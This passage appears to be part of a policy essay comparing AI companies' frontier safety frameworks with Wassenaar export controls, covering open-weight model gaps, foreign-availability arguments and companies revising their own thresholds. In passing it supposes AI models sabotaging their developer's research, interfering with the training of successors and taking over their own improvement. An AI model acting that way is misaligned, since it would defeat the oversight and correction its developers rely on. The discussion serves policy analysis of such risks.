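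The policy also has clauses with the opposite effect. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic must match those safeguards. Both clauses depend on Anthropic knowing about its competitors' models and safeguards, and the company concedes that it often won't.

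Google DeepMind's clause is the broadest. The company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, says they will protect society only if all relevant companies adopt them, and says its own adoption may depend on what others do. This describes the problem fairly but gives outsiders little idea of when the company would depart from its framework.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

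The gap between open and closed models determines how long a developer or government can hope to deny anyone a capability by controlling closed models. Shortly before the Diffusion Rule, Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated the gap at about a year in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*. It has since narrowed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on general benchmarks. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six months. The research group Epoch AI (2026) found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

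All of these are shorter than the 21 months a Wassenaar change takes to go from proposal to EU law when it succeeds at the first attempt. Suppose, for example, that a government had decided on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, to seek a multilateral control on the weights of models with the same cyber abilities.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI designates Astra Critical |
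| Mid-February 2027 | Next deadline for Wassenaar proposals |
| March to April 2027 | A comparable open-weight model appears, if the cyber gap stays at six to seven months |
| December 2027 | Earliest adoption by the Plenary |
| November 2028 | EU law takes effect, at the usual pace |

On these assumptions, anyone could download a comparable model about 20 months before European exporters needed a licence for the closed one. An annual cycle would be too slow even without the initial wait for a deadline, because the EU's implementation lag alone, about eleven and a half months, is longer than every gap that Raschka and Epoch AI measured.

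The projection could be wrong by many months. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to whether a model can break into well-protected systems, and the last step to that ability might take longer than the average step. Open-weight developers may choose not to publish such a model, or their governments may stop them. Companies test their strongest models before releasing them, so a gap measured from public releases understates their head start. But the gap would have to be about four times as long for the Wassenaar timetable to match it.

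A single government can act in time, as with the remote-access rule, which was due to take effect on the day it was published. Anthropic has also issued new versions of its policy as little as four weeks apart. For frontier models, these are the only update procedures now in use that are fast enough to keep ahead of open-weight developers.

### Does availability justify weaker safeguards?

In some ways the foreign availability argument fits AI models better than it fitted computers. Under the US test, foreign suppliers must be able to provide a sufficient quantity, which was hard to prove for wafer saws and personal computers. One published copy of a model's weights is enough to supply everyone. But users still need chips to run the model, so limits on chips can still have some effect after it is public, particularly on users who want to run thousands of copies.

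Quality is harder to judge. A model that trails by three months may look comparable on a benchmark and still fail at the one task that matters to an attacker. Even a short delay can be valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders who get a capable model six months before attackers can download one have time to find and fix flaws. An exporter of machine tools, by contrast, would have seen six months of denial as a nuisance with no military benefit.

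The analogy fails when people conclude that a capability is harmless because it is widely available. A company that stops refusing dangerous biology questions because an open model answers them has accepted that refusal no longer keeps the answers from a determined user, but the answers are no safer. The sensible response is to add safeguards that still work when everyone has access. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic intends to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, recommend ways to detect and respond to the threat early, and share them with governments. OpenAI's framework similarly refers to better cyber defence and preparation for pandemics.

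Many safeguards also have nothing to do with who can access a model. Crossing a capability threshold may require a company to monitor how its own staff use a model, or to check that the model would not sabotage the company's research. A rival's release does not affect the case for these measures. If Anthropic's model might interfere with the training of its successor, that risk is the same even if people can download an equally capable model from China. The availability of a rival model matters only for safeguards against customer misuse and theft, and only to the extent that the rival model is as good.

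There is a reasonable case for relaxing some restrictions on customers. Strict refusals hinder legitimate researchers, who may turn to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The company then loses sight of the few users it ought to worry about. But most people use whatever product is most convenient, as officials argued about encryption in the 1990s, and a careless or impulsive person may not bother to set up an open model. A company that cites the availability of open models as a reason to relax restrictions should have to provide evidence of how many people would be put off, because a benchmark score shows only that an alternative exists.

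### Quick revision by an interested party

A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI can correct a bad threshold in its own framework in weeks, and nobody outside the company can block a change, even one that makes its products easier to sell. Wassenaar members also face commercial pressure, but a German delegation that wants to help German exporters must persuade 41 other governments.

Some of Anthropic's revisions look convenient. In 2024 it acknowledged that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and its new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The company said frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next level of security had to withstand, and eight days later it put that level into effect for the first time. It reasoned that the dangers at that level came mostly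 from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and much less from theft by a few employees. Both explanations are plausible, but a company that has just missed a requirement, or is about to become subject to one, is badly placed to judge whether the requirement is too strict.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defended the 2026 rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Many readers had nevertheless thought the policy bound the company. He argued that the new version states more honestly what a company can promise alone. This is a good argument for changing the description, but it also amounts to conceding the critics' main point, that the earlier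 commitments were weakest in the circumstances where people would most need them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related complaint. It praises version 2 for a clearer structure and for taking risks from the company's own use of its models seriously. But the framework's sections on safeguards don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so in the critic's view it "isn't much of a commitment". A company can leave a threshold unchanged while accepting weaker evidence that a model is below it or that the safeguards are adequate. Similarly, the United States kept its chip limits but changed how officials judged applications.

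The tests matter as much as the threshold. Since 2024 Anthropic has not fixed its evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. OpenAI combines test results with "holistic judgment". Fixed tests would soon be out of date, and a model might do well on a published one without being dangerous. But outsiders can seldom repeat a company's judgement about its own unreleased model, whereas a customs officer with the same data sheet can correct an exporter who misreads a wavelength limit. Anthropic's policy requires that outside reviewers see the full risk report if it covers a model beyond the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information.

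Companies sometimes tighten their own rules. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No government had ordered it to. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, that responsible practices spread because recruits and customers favour the companies that adopt them. But he also calls competition toward lower standards "very real" and proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Companies would have less need for a law that imposes restraint on their rivals if voluntary restraint were stable.

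OpenAI similarly wants developers to agree on limits that rise as confidence in safety improves, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on the website ai-today.org. The company suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of a common yardstick. Perplexity would work much like a control parameter because each company can calculate it in the same way, but it is far from a measure of danger. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer must show to pass it.
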